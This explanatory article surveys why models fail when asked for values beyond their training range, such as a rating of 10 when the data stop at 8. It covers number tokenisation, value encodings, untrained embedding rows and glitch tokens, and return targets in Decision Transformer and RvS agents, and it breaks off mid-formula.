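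Accuracy can drop sharply just past the training range. A model with 100 million parameters got nearly 100% of its whole-number additions right at eight digits and 0% at nine. Its answers to nine-digit problems were off in length by about one digit on average, usually too short, and only about half of their digits were correct. Yang and colleagues explain that two rules fit the training data equally well. One is to line up the digits, add them and carry, and the other does the same but limits answers to at most eight digits. Similarly, two story models can agree on every rating up to 8 and disagree at 10.

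Which rule a model followed depended partly on its positional encoding, the part of a transformer that supplies token order. The model that collapsed at nine digits used rotary encoding, as do Llama and many other models. Models with ALiBi, which weakens attention between distant tokens, or with no positional encoding did better on longer numbers. Rotary encoding was more accurate inside the trained range, so choosing a design by its score there would have favored the one that failed on longer numbers. After only a million training examples, models with rotary encoding got 97% of the digits right in eight-digit sums, compared with 78% for models without positional encoding and 23% for ALiBi.

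#### Commas that change the answer

The large commercial models of the time showed a related weakness. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions with numbers of seven to nine digits, after eight worked examples in the prompt. One of their problems was 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokeniser cuts these numbers from the left:

| | First chunk | Second chunk | Third chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
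| 8302080 | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| 3529456 | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| 11831536 | 118 | 315 | 36 |

The last chunk of the answer has two digits and the last chunk of each input has one, so the answer's chunks don't line up with those of the inputs. Commas in the usual places (8,302,080) make the tokeniser split the numbers from the right, which lines the chunks up. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

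Replacing the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash marks produced similar gains, so the familiarity of commas in large numbers doesn't explain the improvement. Extra tokens that didn't change the alignment brought no such gain, so additional computing steps don't explain it either.

Nearly all of the loss in accuracy was on sums whose answer had more digits than either input. GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of these when the numbers were written without commas. In its wrong answers, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was always wrong. When the answer was the same length as one of the inputs, accuracy was about the same for both ways of splitting the digits into chunks. Going from seven digits to eight changes which digits share a chunk, just as going from 9 to 10 changes the place value of the leading digit when each digit has its own token.

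The model could also add the commas itself. When the worked examples repeated the numbers with commas before adding them, accuracy was nearly as high as on problems that had commas from the start. A developer could similarly try having the story model restate the request in words before it writes, although a correct restatement wouldn't guarantee a better story.

#### Newer models

More recent systems are better, but they still lose accuracy on longer numbers when they answer directly. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on whole-number addition and found nearly 100% accuracy for numbers of up to four digits, 80% for five to eight, around 40% for nine to fourteen and 15% for fifteen to twenty. Kreitner and colleagues tested GPT-5 on addition and subtraction of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. It got 76.6% of the problems exactly right with minimal reasoning, using 21 tokens per problem,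 and 98.4% with maximum reasoning, using about 3,800.

Comparing numbers is much easier. In the same tests, every model found the largest or smallest number in a list at least 95% of the time. A current language model that writes bad stories for a request of 10 can therefore probably tell that 10 is more than 8, and the more likely cause is how it connects the number to the story.

A step from 8 to 10 adds a digit, which is a reason for caution, at least with older models. Yang and colleagues found that models were worse at picking the larger of two whole numbers when the numbers differed in length than when they had the same length and the same first digits, although the second task looks harder. They suspect that models compare digit by digit and make poor use of length.

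### Encodings that carry the value

A developer who trains a model from scratch can feed in the value directly instead of using ordinary number tokens. One method, Golkar and colleagues' xVal, multiplies a learned vector by the number. Kreitner and colleagues point out that, because of layer normalisation, xVal has to scale all inputs to between −5 and 5. If the developer scales the ratings so that the observed maximum of 8 becomes 5, a request for 10 enters as 6.25, outside that range. Scaling so that 10 becomes 5 leaves room for the request, but the training stories still include no input above 4.

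FoNE, another method they tested, represents a number by sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten, so each number is a set of positions on circles. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles, without carrying digits, but Kreitner and colleagues prove that a network has to recover the digits from the angles to multiply. If the training ratings run from 1 to 8, a rating of 10 falls next to 1 on the circle that repeats every 10, though FoNE's longer circles can separate the two.

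Their own method, BitTokens, feeds in the 64 bits that computers usually use to store a number. One bit is for the sign, 11 for a power of two and 52 for a multiplier between 1 and 2. The number 8 is 1 × 2³, and 5 is 1.25 × 2². The number 10 is 1.25 × 2³, so it has the same multiplier as 5 and the same power of two as 8. Each of these bits has occurred in the story collection, and only the combination is new.

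The response to this new combination still depends on what the network learned. The bit that adds a quarter to the multiplier is on only for the ratings 5 and 7, where it is worth one point. A network that learned "one point" would treat a request for 10 as a 9, while one that learned the format's rule, by which the same bit is worth twice as much at the next power of two, would treat it as a 10. BitTokens also include the bits of the reciprocal, and no rating in the collection has a reciprocal with the same power of two as 1/10.

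Kreitner and colleagues trained small models of 117 million parameters with each method on several number tasks together with ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Encoding | Largest or smallest in a list | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | 99.1 | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| One digit per token | 99.1 | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 |
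| xVal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| FoNE | 85.9 | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| BitTokens | 99.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, about $10^{-14}$ to $10^{15}$, so these scores don't measure extrapolation. The 64-bit format can represent values up to about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, but training only on numbers below $10^{15}$ doesn't cover the bit patterns of larger ones. The comparison also puts xVal at a disadvantage, because it had to fit this wide range into its own narrow one. It would be much better suited to ratings from 1 to 10.

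#### Adding the value to the digits

Some researchers keep the digits and add a token for the value. Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?*, calculate this extra token as a weighted sum of the digits' embeddings, with larger weights for digits further to the left. For a two-digit number the weights are 1.5 and 0.25, so the extra token for 10 is 1.5 times the embedding of "1" plus 0.25 times the embedding of "0". The extra token for a single digit is that digit's embedding. The method improved small models by up to 6.17%, but its extra token for 10 comes mostly from the embedding of "1", the label of the worst stories.

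Dutulescu and colleagues instead compute the extra token with a small trained network and place it before the digits. They do not feed the plain number into that network because the result is unstable for large magnitudes and insensitive to small differences between fractions. One version of the network has a fixed number of places for digits, and the other processes the digits in sequence, so it accepts numbers of any length. Both also receive the digit count, which would be 1 for every rating in the story collection and 2 for a request of 10.

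The two versions got 72.0% and 72.4% of the answers exactly right on a set of arithmetic and comparison tasks, while a model with ordinary digit tokens got 68.7%. The advantage persisted up to seven digits, where the second version scored 64.2% and the ordinary model 61.3%. The training numbers had at most seven digits, and the experiment did not test longer ones.

They also tested NumeroLogic, which writes the number of digits in front of the number as text. It scored highest on one-digit and two-digit numbers (83.7% and 78.0%) but lowest overall (63.3%). It would particularly help the story model, because a "2" before "10" and a "1" before "1" would give the network different activations at the leading "1". However, the digit count "2" would itself be new, since every rating in the collection has one digit.

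These methods are difficult to add to a finished language model. Yang and colleagues changed the tokeniser, positional encoding or number format of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning, and every change gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of number tasks helped a great deal, and on some tasks the model matched or beat GPT-4o. They attribute this improvement to a lack of variety in the numbers and tasks of the original training data. The equivalent for the story model would be to add rated stories from another collection that includes 9s and 10s, so that the model trains on stories preceded by "10" before anyone requests one.

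## Tags with their own embedding, and tags never seen in training

A tag is a single symbol with its own row in the embedding table, so a network cannot infer the meaning of an unfamiliar tag from its parts, as it sometimes can with digits. Suppose the developer labels the stories with the tags q1 to q8 instead of numbers. The developer also adds q10 to the vocabulary in case stories with that rating turn up later, but the training data never includes any. A request for q10 still runs without an error because the table has a row for it, and the network receives whatever numbers that row contains.

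### What training does to an unused row

Gradient descent changes the row for q8 whenever a batch of training examples contains a story with that tag. The row for q10 never enters the network during training, so it cannot affect the loss, and its gradient is exactly zero at every step. It keeps its random starting values unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. With learning rate $\eta_t$ at step $t$ and decay $\lambda$, the length of an unused row $e$ after $T$ steps is

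$$\|e_T\| = \|e_0\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step leaves 99.997% of the embedding's length. About 5% remains after 100,000 steps, and about a ten-trillionth after a million.

*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this formula on OLMoE, a language model with public training text. The model's embedding table has 251 rows of almost zero length. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, while every token that did occur had a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. All but one of the 251 rows had a length between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which fits the decay the formula predicts for the model's training schedule.

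Many vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible byte values, but UTF-8, the standard way to store text, never uses 13 of them, so those 13 tokens cannot occur in ordinary text. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined four models and found that, in each one, the high byte values whose rows were far shorter than trained rows were exactly these 13.

Moderate shrinking has a limited effect because the first normalisation layer rescales the row. Suppose a row has 1,024 entries and a starting length of 1, and the normalisation adds the usual constant of 10⁻⁶ to avoid division by zero. If the row shrinks to 5% of its starting length, normalisation brings it back to 84% of the standard size, and it still points in its random direction. If its length falls to 10⁻¹², the normalised row is less than a billionth of the standard size, which is effectively zero.

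Liu and colleagues found that a blank does little harm in a transformer if another token precedes it, because the first attention layer fills the position with information from earlier tokens. The position for q10 would then contain information about the start of the text but none about the rating. Gated models such as Mamba, which use a running memory instead of attention, multiply that memory by a factor that is zero when the input is zero, so the blank persists through many layers.

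This can cause trouble if the developer of a gated model later obtains stories rated 10 and continues training with them. Gradients for a blank row can be more than 30 orders of magnitude too large. Common training software rescales all gradients when their total is too large. Here the total overflows, so the software sets every gradient to zero. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on Telugu text, this happened on 19.8% of steps. Rescaling the embedding table's gradients separately solved the problem, and each blank row recovered at its first use.

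### When the output layer shares the table

Many models use the same embedding table for input and output. The logit for a token is then the dot product of the last layer's activations and the token's row, so every row affects every prediction, even if its token never occurs in training. If q10 never occurs, each training step moves its row slightly away from the activations for which the model gave q10 any probability. These updates make the model less likely to predict q10 as the next token, but they carry no information about story quality.

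All unused rows receive nearly the same pushes, so they become alike. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that for gradient descent with weight decay, each step multiplies the distance between two unused rows by at most

$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p$$

where $r$ is the greatest possible length of the final activations and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives to either token on the training examples. The distance shrinks once $p$ is below $\lambda / r^2$. With a decay of 0.1 and a length of 10, that happens at a probability of 0.001, and a model that fits its data well gives unused tokens far less.

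Small transformers trained with AdamW, the optimiser most developers use, showed the same effect, although the proof does not cover AdamW. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the rows for these reserved tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model, with 27 billion, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. If q9 and q10 were both unused in such a model, a request for either could produce nearly the same stories.

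Sharing the table also prevents near-zero rows. In a survey of openly available models, Liu and colleagues found reachable near-zero rows in 67 of 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 models with a shared table.

### Four ways to fill the row

The developer can also overwrite the row for q10 after training. To predict the result, suppose the network infers quality from one direction in embedding space. All tags started near zero along it, and training moved the tags of good stories one way and those of bad stories the other. Say q1 ended at −3.5 and q8 at 3.5, with neighbouring tags one unit apart.

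| Row for q10 | Position along the quality direction | Likely stories | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Near 0 | Average, perhaps erratic | The network ignores the random values in other directions |
| Zeros | 0 | Average | The middle of the tags lies near 0 |
| Copy of q8 | 3.5 | The same as for q8 | Nothing further |
| Line from q7 through q8 | 5.5 | Possibly better than for q8 | The tags lie in order along the direction, and the network's response continues past q8 |

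The result of setting q10's embedding to random values or zeros depends on where training placed the other tags. If q1 lay at 1 and q8 at 8, a position of 0 would be below the worst rating in the collection, and a request for q10 could produce stories worse than those rated 1. Only copying q8's embedding has a certain outcome, because the network then receives exactly the same input as for q8.

Liu and colleagues also tried resetting the rows of unused tokens to an average. This prevented the lost updates but changed models' scores for rare tokens. In one model, the loss on rare tokens rose from 3.8 to 9.8. For the story tags, the average of the eight trained rows would lie in the middle of the quality direction, where one would expect average stories.

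#### When the line works

Continuing the line from q7 through q8 means taking two more steps of the same size:

$$e_{10} = e_8 + 2(e_8 - e_7) = 3e_8 - 2e_7$$

Nothing in the architecture puts q7 next to q8. If the developer had swapped the names of q3 and q8 before training, training would have gone the same way, so any order among the rows has to come from the stories. Some order would plausibly emerge, since stories rated 7 presumably have more in common with stories rated 8 than with those rated 1, and similar stories push their tags in similar directions.

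The formula also magnifies errors. If the rows follow a straight line but each is off by an independent random error of typical size $\sigma$, the error in the new row is about $3.6\sigma$. A least-squares line fitted to the rows of all eight tags has an error of $0.92\sigma$ at tag 10, so it is the better choice if the whole series is straight.

In the worst case, training barely moves the rows from their random starting values. Two random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the new row would be 3.6 times as long as an ordinary one, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to q8 and −0.55 to q7. Normalisation removes the extra length, and the network then receives something like q8 minus the peculiarities of q7, most of which have nothing to do with quality.

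The developer can test the method on a tag whose stories are available by fitting a line through q1 to q6, calculating where q8 should be, and replacing the real row with the result. If readers rate the stories generated with this row about as highly as ordinary 8s, the tags lie on a usable line at least that far. Success would not show what happens at 10. If the rows follow a line, the row for a rating $c$ has the form $c\,w + b$, as for a scalar input, so the network's response beyond 8 may continue, level off or go wrong for the same reasons as with a scalar.

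### Tokens that language models hardly saw in training

Language models have many tokens that rarely or never occurred in their training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens while clustering the embeddings of GPT models. The tokens nearest the cluster centres were often odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " externalToEVA". Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of the whole embedding table, although the researchers first suspected that their embeddings were the shortest.

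Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and used ChatGPT to narrow down the failures. Of the 374 problematic tokens that remained, they classed about 133 as truly weird. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The GPT-3 model answered some requests by claiming it could not hear the user, spelling out an unrelated word or insulting the user. Some answers changed from one attempt to the next even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely token.

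Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the developers built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on a more selective collection. Strings from online shops, game logs and forums could then have tokens that were barely trained.

Land and Bartolo (2024) turned the search into a general method in *Fishing for Magikarp*. For models with separate tables, they look for input rows of unusually small length. For models with a shared table, they average the rows of known unused tokens and look for rows that point in nearly the same direction. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

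| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Shared table | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Yes | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | No | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | No | 10 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | No | 556 of 2,540 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Yes | 3,161 of 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | Yes | 800 of 5,117 |

GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser but different training text, which probably explains why it has more under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's tokeniser was built from the same text the model was trained on, and it has very few. For OLMo, whose training text is public, Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 tokens. It confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were in the top 2%, so testing only the top 2% missed 16.

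*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists. It tested every token in two models on repetition, spelling and counting characters. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least one task for 17.17% of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B for 11.86%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a model may well fail to count the characters in a token it otherwise handles correctly.

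Their repair replaces a faulty token with smaller tokens that spell the same string. Across ten models, it fixed 85.10% of the faulty tokens without breaking any normal ones. It cannot help an opaque tag such as q10, which has no smaller parts with a known meaning. If the developer removed q10 from the vocabulary, the tokeniser would split the string into a letter and a number, and the model's response would depend on how it handles digits.

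Repeating a token is a harder test than using it as a condition value, because the model also has to generate the token. These failure rates therefore don't predict how often an unseen tag would spoil a story. But the failures do show that an under-trained embedding row can lead to a specific wrong output, such as "distribute", rather than a vague average.

A few training examples may not be enough to avoid this. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to tokens occurring too rarely to form stable embeddings. If the collection contained three stories tagged q10, the tag's row would no longer be random, but it could reflect the subject or style of those stories as much as their quality.

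### Tags that are ordinary words

The developer could use words as tags, with "terrible" for the worst stories and "very good" for the 8s, and save "superb" for a 10. No story in the collection is labeled "superb", but a model pretrained on web text has a well-trained embedding for it. The word often appeared in praise during pretraining, so the network probably already processes it much like "very good".

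How much this helps depends on what fine-tuning changes. If the model learns the ratings by adjusting how its later layers respond to praise, "superb" benefits too. If it learns mainly by changing the embedding rows of the words in the fine-tuning data, the row for "superb" keeps its pretrained values and gains no new link to the stories. The developer can reduce this risk by freezing the embedding table during fine-tuning.

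Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 3 model on logic puzzles, using different tokens as names for the propositions. The model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the names were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were reserved unused tokens. The adjectives stood for arbitrary propositions, so their meaning didn't help solve the puzzles. The difference shows that an unused token's embedding is a poor starting point for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a word's meaning carries over to a new task.

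Ordinary words used as tags also bring unwanted associations. Advertisements and sarcastic reviews use "superb" too, and a model may respond to it by writing like a publisher's blurb. An opaque tag avoids this but starts without any meaning.

As a compromise, the developer can give each opaque tag the embedding of a suitable word before fine-tuning, so that q8 starts as "good" and q10 as "superb". The embedding for q10 would then start beyond q8 in whatever direction the pretrained model uses for praise. During fine-tuning, the other tags may move away from their words while q10 stays where it started, so the developer would still need to freeze the embeddings or move q10 along with the others.

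### Score bins and the top tag

Most systems that use tags never receive one they didn't see in training, because their developers create the tags from the data. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, divided the range of scores into bins, gave each bin its own token, and requested the top bin after training. They describe an earlier method, Quark, as doing much the same to control properties such as toxicity and sentiment. Korbak and colleagues used two bins, and their "good" tag marks the higher one. Castillo and colleagues have since extended that method to many more features. Control codes in CTRL mostly name the source or subject of a text, so there is no higher value to request.

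In the main tests by Sodhi and colleagues, a reply to a customer scored 1 if it was similar enough to what a human had written and 0 otherwise, so there were only two tags. They compared a model fine-tuned with these tags to one fine-tuned only on the replies that scored 1. On three sets of conversations, the methods raised the average score by between 1.5% and 5% over the original model. The researchers expect tags to work better than training only on the replies that scored 1 only when the other replies contain useful information that the original model has not already learned.

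A request for the top bin is always within the training range, but it is a request for a typical member of the bin, not the best one. Suppose 10% of the stories are rated 7 and 5% are rated 8. If one tag covers both, the average rating under that tag is 7.3. The developer accepts a lower average than a tag for the 8s alone would have, but gets three times as many training examples for the tag.

Whether the developer can still request something unseen depends on how they bin the ratings. If they fix five bins on the 10-point scale in advance, from 1–2 to 9–10, the top bin is empty and its tag has an untrained row, like q10. If they instead sort the stories by rating and split the list into equal fifths, every tag has examples. The top tag then stands for the highest-rated fifth of this collection, whatever those ratings are, so the same tag could cover different ratings in another collection.

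### Position numbers, from a table or from a formula

Language models also need to know each token's position in the text, and developers have tried both learned tables and formulas for this. A learned table has one row per position, so a table with 1,024 rows has none for position 1,025. If a table has 2,048 rows but no training text was longer than 1,024 tokens, the second half of its rows went unused in training, like q10.

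A formula provides a value for any position. Rotary encoding turns parts of the attention vectors by an angle proportional to the position, so it can calculate the angle for position 5,000 as easily as for position 5. But the layers that use the angle have trained only on shorter texts. In the addition tests by Yang and colleagues, a model with rotary encoding got almost all sums right within its training range and none one digit past it, while ALiBi, another formula, did better. The accuracy of the output therefore depends on which formula is used and on what the network learned to do with it.

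Lazić and colleagues point to earlier work in which randomised position encodings helped models handle longer arithmetic problems than those in training. With conventional encodings, positions beyond the training length have values the network was not trained on, and randomising the values during training reduces this problem.

A developer could also use a formula for the rating tags, calculating the row for q10 from the number 10 in the same way as the rows for q1 to q8. The tag would then be a numeric input. Randomising the tags would not help as it does with position numbers, because arbitrary position numbers still preserve the order of the tokens, while labelling a story rated 8 as q10 would teach the model that q10 means an 8.

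### Fitted items and general rules

The problem with q10 fits an older argument about neural networks, which Rocha and colleagues trace to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. If a network represents each item by its own parameters, fitted to examples of that item, it can't apply a general rule to an item that had no examples. Rocha and colleagues illustrate this with family relations. A model can learn vectors for Alice, Bob, Charlie and "parent" such that adding "parent" to Alice's vector gives roughly Bob's, and adding it again gives roughly Charlie's. A new family has no fitted vectors, so the model can't apply the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, even though the rule holds for that family too.

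For the story model, the rule would be "the tag for $n$ means a story that readers rate $n$". The model has learned eight separate facts that fit this rule. Even a model that had learned the rule itself could not apply it to q10, because nothing connects that tag's embedding row to the number 10.

The argument does not apply to all neural networks. Rocha and colleagues discuss two that avoid the problem by keeping an item's identity away from the part that has to generalise. ESBN has an external memory that pairs abstract keys with the representations of images. The part of the network that learns the rule receives only the keys, so it applies rules such as "same or different" almost perfectly to images it has never processed. GraIL, which predicts missing links in a network of facts, describes each entity by its position relative to the two entities whose link is being predicted. It therefore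 works for entities, and even whole networks of facts, that were absent from training.

Lazić and colleagues tested transformers on logic puzzles with propositions whose names had never occurred in training. An ordinary transformer failed, often by replacing an unseen name with a familiar one. Adding attention heads that copy a token's embedding straight to the output helped when only one name was new and training had used enough different names (up to 9,600). It did not help when all names were new, probably because the embeddings of the unseen names had become so similar. Freezing the embedding table at its random starting values, or resetting it every 100 steps, kept the embeddings distinct. Models could then handle puzzles made entirely of new names if training had been varied enough or if they had the copying heads.

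These solutions work for symbols whose meaning comes from the surrounding text. The text of a logic puzzle specifies what follows from each proposition, so the network only has to tell the names apart. But a rating tag's embedding is the network's only source of information that the user wants a better story. Keeping the embedding for q10 distinct from the one for q9 would not supply that information.

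The developer could instead convey the meaning of an unseen rating through the rest of the prompt. One way is to train the model on pairs of stories about the same subject, labeled with the difference in rating, so that it learns to write a story two points better than the one in the prompt. Pairs rated 1 and 3, or 6 and 8, would all have the label "two points better". To request a 10, the developer would give the model a story rated 8 and that label. Both are familiar from training, but no training example with that label begins with an 8, and the model could still respond by writing another 8.

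## Agents and image generators asked for more than the best recorded score

Researchers have mostly used agents to measure what happens when a model is asked for a score above the highest in its training data, because a game or simulator computes the score and no human readers are needed to judge the result.

Most of the evidence concerns two methods, Decision Transformer and RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning). RvS does the same job as Decision Transformer with a plain feedforward network.

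### How the target reaches the agent

Both methods label every step $t$ of a recorded episode with the return still to come, $g_t$, and train the network to predict the recorded action from the state and $g_t$. To run the trained agent, the user chooses the first value, $g_1$, and the program subtracts each reward from this value as the agent collects it.

Decision Transformer receives the last 20 to 50 steps of the episode, each as three tokens: the return still to come, the state and the action. The return is input as a single number, and in the robot tasks layer normalisation rescales its vector separately from the state's vector.

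RvS receives only the current state and one number. Instead of the total, it uses the average reward still needed per step,

$$\omega_t = \frac{g_t}{H - t + 1}$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of an episode. In the version that Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated robots, the network has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units.

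These choices matter when the target is out of reach. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the best recording earns a steady 3 points per step, for a return of 3,000. Someone sets a target of 5,000, and the agent does exactly as well as the best recording:

| Steps completed | Return still requested | Return the best recording still collects | Reward per step that RvS is asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
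| 0 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 7 |
| 900 | 2,300 | 300 | 23 |
| 990 | 2,030 | 30 | 203 |

After about 670 steps, the number that Decision Transformer receives is back below 3,000. The recordings contain such values, but never so late in an episode. The number that RvS receives moves further from the training range with every step, from 1.7 times the highest value in the recordings at the start to 68 times near the end.

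### The sweep of 2021

Chen and colleagues varied the target over a wide range and plotted the average return at each value. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, and matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In some games, such as Seaquest, they could also set targets above the best episode in the data, and they concluded that the agent is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

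Their main results on four Atari games can be used to check that conclusion, because they also trained the same transformer to imitate the recordings without any target. The table gives raw game scores, averaged over three training runs.

| Game | Target | Target compared with the best in the data | Decision Transformer | Same network, no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | About equal | 76.9 | 40.9 |
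| Pong | 20 | About equal | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About 5 times | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About 5 times | 1,129 | 969 |

It nearly doubled the score where the target was about equal to the observed maximum, but made little difference where the target was five times the maximum. The 160-point gap in Seaquest is smaller than the spread between training runs, which was 189 for Decision Transformer.

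The last two rows also contain an odd result. If 1,450 is about five times the best return in the Seaquest data, that return was about 290, yet the network without a target scored more than three times as much. A network that imitates good and bad episodes alike should not beat the best of them by so much. The recorded returns and the final scores are probably in different units. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly cap each reward at 1, while a hit in Seaquest is worth 20 points or more. If the recorded returns use capped rewards and the final scores use game points, an agent can pass the best recorded return without playing any better than the recordings. Pong would not be affected, since each of its points counts as 1. The Seaquest result is therefore weak evidence that a high target makes an agent play better than the recordings.

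The results on robot tasks are clearer. Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with a network that imitated only the tenth of recorded steps that came from the highest-return episodes. The recordings came from agents of middling skill. They asked Decision Transformer for returns at or near expert level, except on HalfCheetah, where half that level worked better. Across eight datasets, on a scale where 100 is an expert, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, imitating the best tenth averaged 56.7, and imitating all the steps averaged 39.5. Asking for returns far above those in the data therefore led to roughly the same performance as imitating the best of the data.

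### RvS beyond the maximum

Nguyen and colleagues plotted three ways an agent might respond when asked for more than the best recorded score, the same three that are possible when the story model is asked for a 10. In the ideal plot, the line keeps rising to the level of an expert, which they considered hard or even impossible to achieve with mediocre data. They aimed for a line that stays flat after the observed maximum instead of peaking there and dropping steeply.

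Nguyen and colleagues first tested RvS and Decision Transformer on a simulated two-legged walker, using three sets of recordings from D4RL, a standard collection. The "medium" set comes from an agent trained to about a third of an expert's performance. The "replay" set contains what such an agent experienced while it was still learning, and the "expert" set mixes medium and expert episodes. Under high targets, RvS's return held up on the medium and expert sets, but on the replay set it dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. Decision Transformer's return held up on all three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the replay set's many poor episodes, which leave the network few examples of what a high target means.

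They then gave every agent an expert's return as its target, which is well above the returns in the medium and replay sets. The table gives the average over ten training runs. "Repaired" refers to a training change that the researchers propose.

| Robot and recordings | RvS | RvS, repaired | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
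| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Walker, expert | 102.2 | 107.6 | 99.8 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 56.6 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.8 | 110.0 | 95.4 | 103.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

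On HalfCheetah, RvS scored −0.4, slightly worse than random movement, although the recordings include much better behaviour. But RvS beat Decision Transformer on five of the nine datasets, and without HalfCheetah it would average 80.4 against Decision Transformer's 72.7. The feedforward network failed badly on the robot whose target was probably furthest from the data, but it was not worse in general.

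Chen and colleagues' scores support this reading. They set a HalfCheetah target of 6,000, half the expert level, and Decision Transformer scored 42.6 on the medium set and 36.6 on the replay set. Another group set the target to the full expert return, and its Decision Transformer agents scored 42.5 and 34.5. The two groups trained their agents separately, but doubling the target seems to have changed the scores very little.

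A ReLU network's output continues in a straight line outside the training range, so each point added to the target score would push the robot's predicted movements further in the same direction, beyond anything in the recordings. The return-coverage theorem gives no guarantee for such targets because no recording reaches them.

The original RvS researchers reported better scores because they chose a suitable target for each dataset. Nguyen and colleagues object that choosing targets this way requires trial episodes in the environment, which learning from recordings is supposed to avoid.

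### Why the transformer holds

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Decision Transformer can ignore an unfamiliar target return. The return and the state are separate tokens, so the attention layers can rely on the states and give the return little weight. RvS cannot do this because it combines the return and the state in its first layer.

To test this, they joined the return and the state into a single token and left the rest of Decision Transformer unchanged. Over ten training runs, the modified agent's return followed the target closely within the training range but degraded quickly outside it, so the transformer architecture alone does not keep an agent's return from degrading there.

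The experiment supports the idea that separating the return from the state matters, but does not show why. Normalisation could also produce the result, since it makes very high targets nearly identical when the return has its own token, but leaves the state little influence when both share a token. Testing separate tokens without normalisation would help show whether normalisation is responsible. For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with tanh and found no significant difference, but tanh also levels off for large inputs.

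The idea that attention ignores the target is also incomplete. Training included no unfamiliar targets, so the network cannot have learned to ignore them in particular, but it could have learned to give all targets little weight. It can already infer much about the recorded agent's skill from the last 20 steps. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the history helped so much. With only the current step as input, the score in Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

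A network that gives little weight to the target stays stable when the target exceeds the training range, but it also responds less to targets inside that range. In the 2021 sweep, Decision Transformer still followed targets inside the range on every task, so it cannot have ignored the target altogether.

### Training a plateau

The repair has two parts. The first changes how often each episode appears in training. Nguyen and colleagues sort the episodes into 20 bins by return and draw from bin $b$ with a probability proportional to

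$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + \lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{|\bar r_b - r^*|}{\kappa}\right)$$

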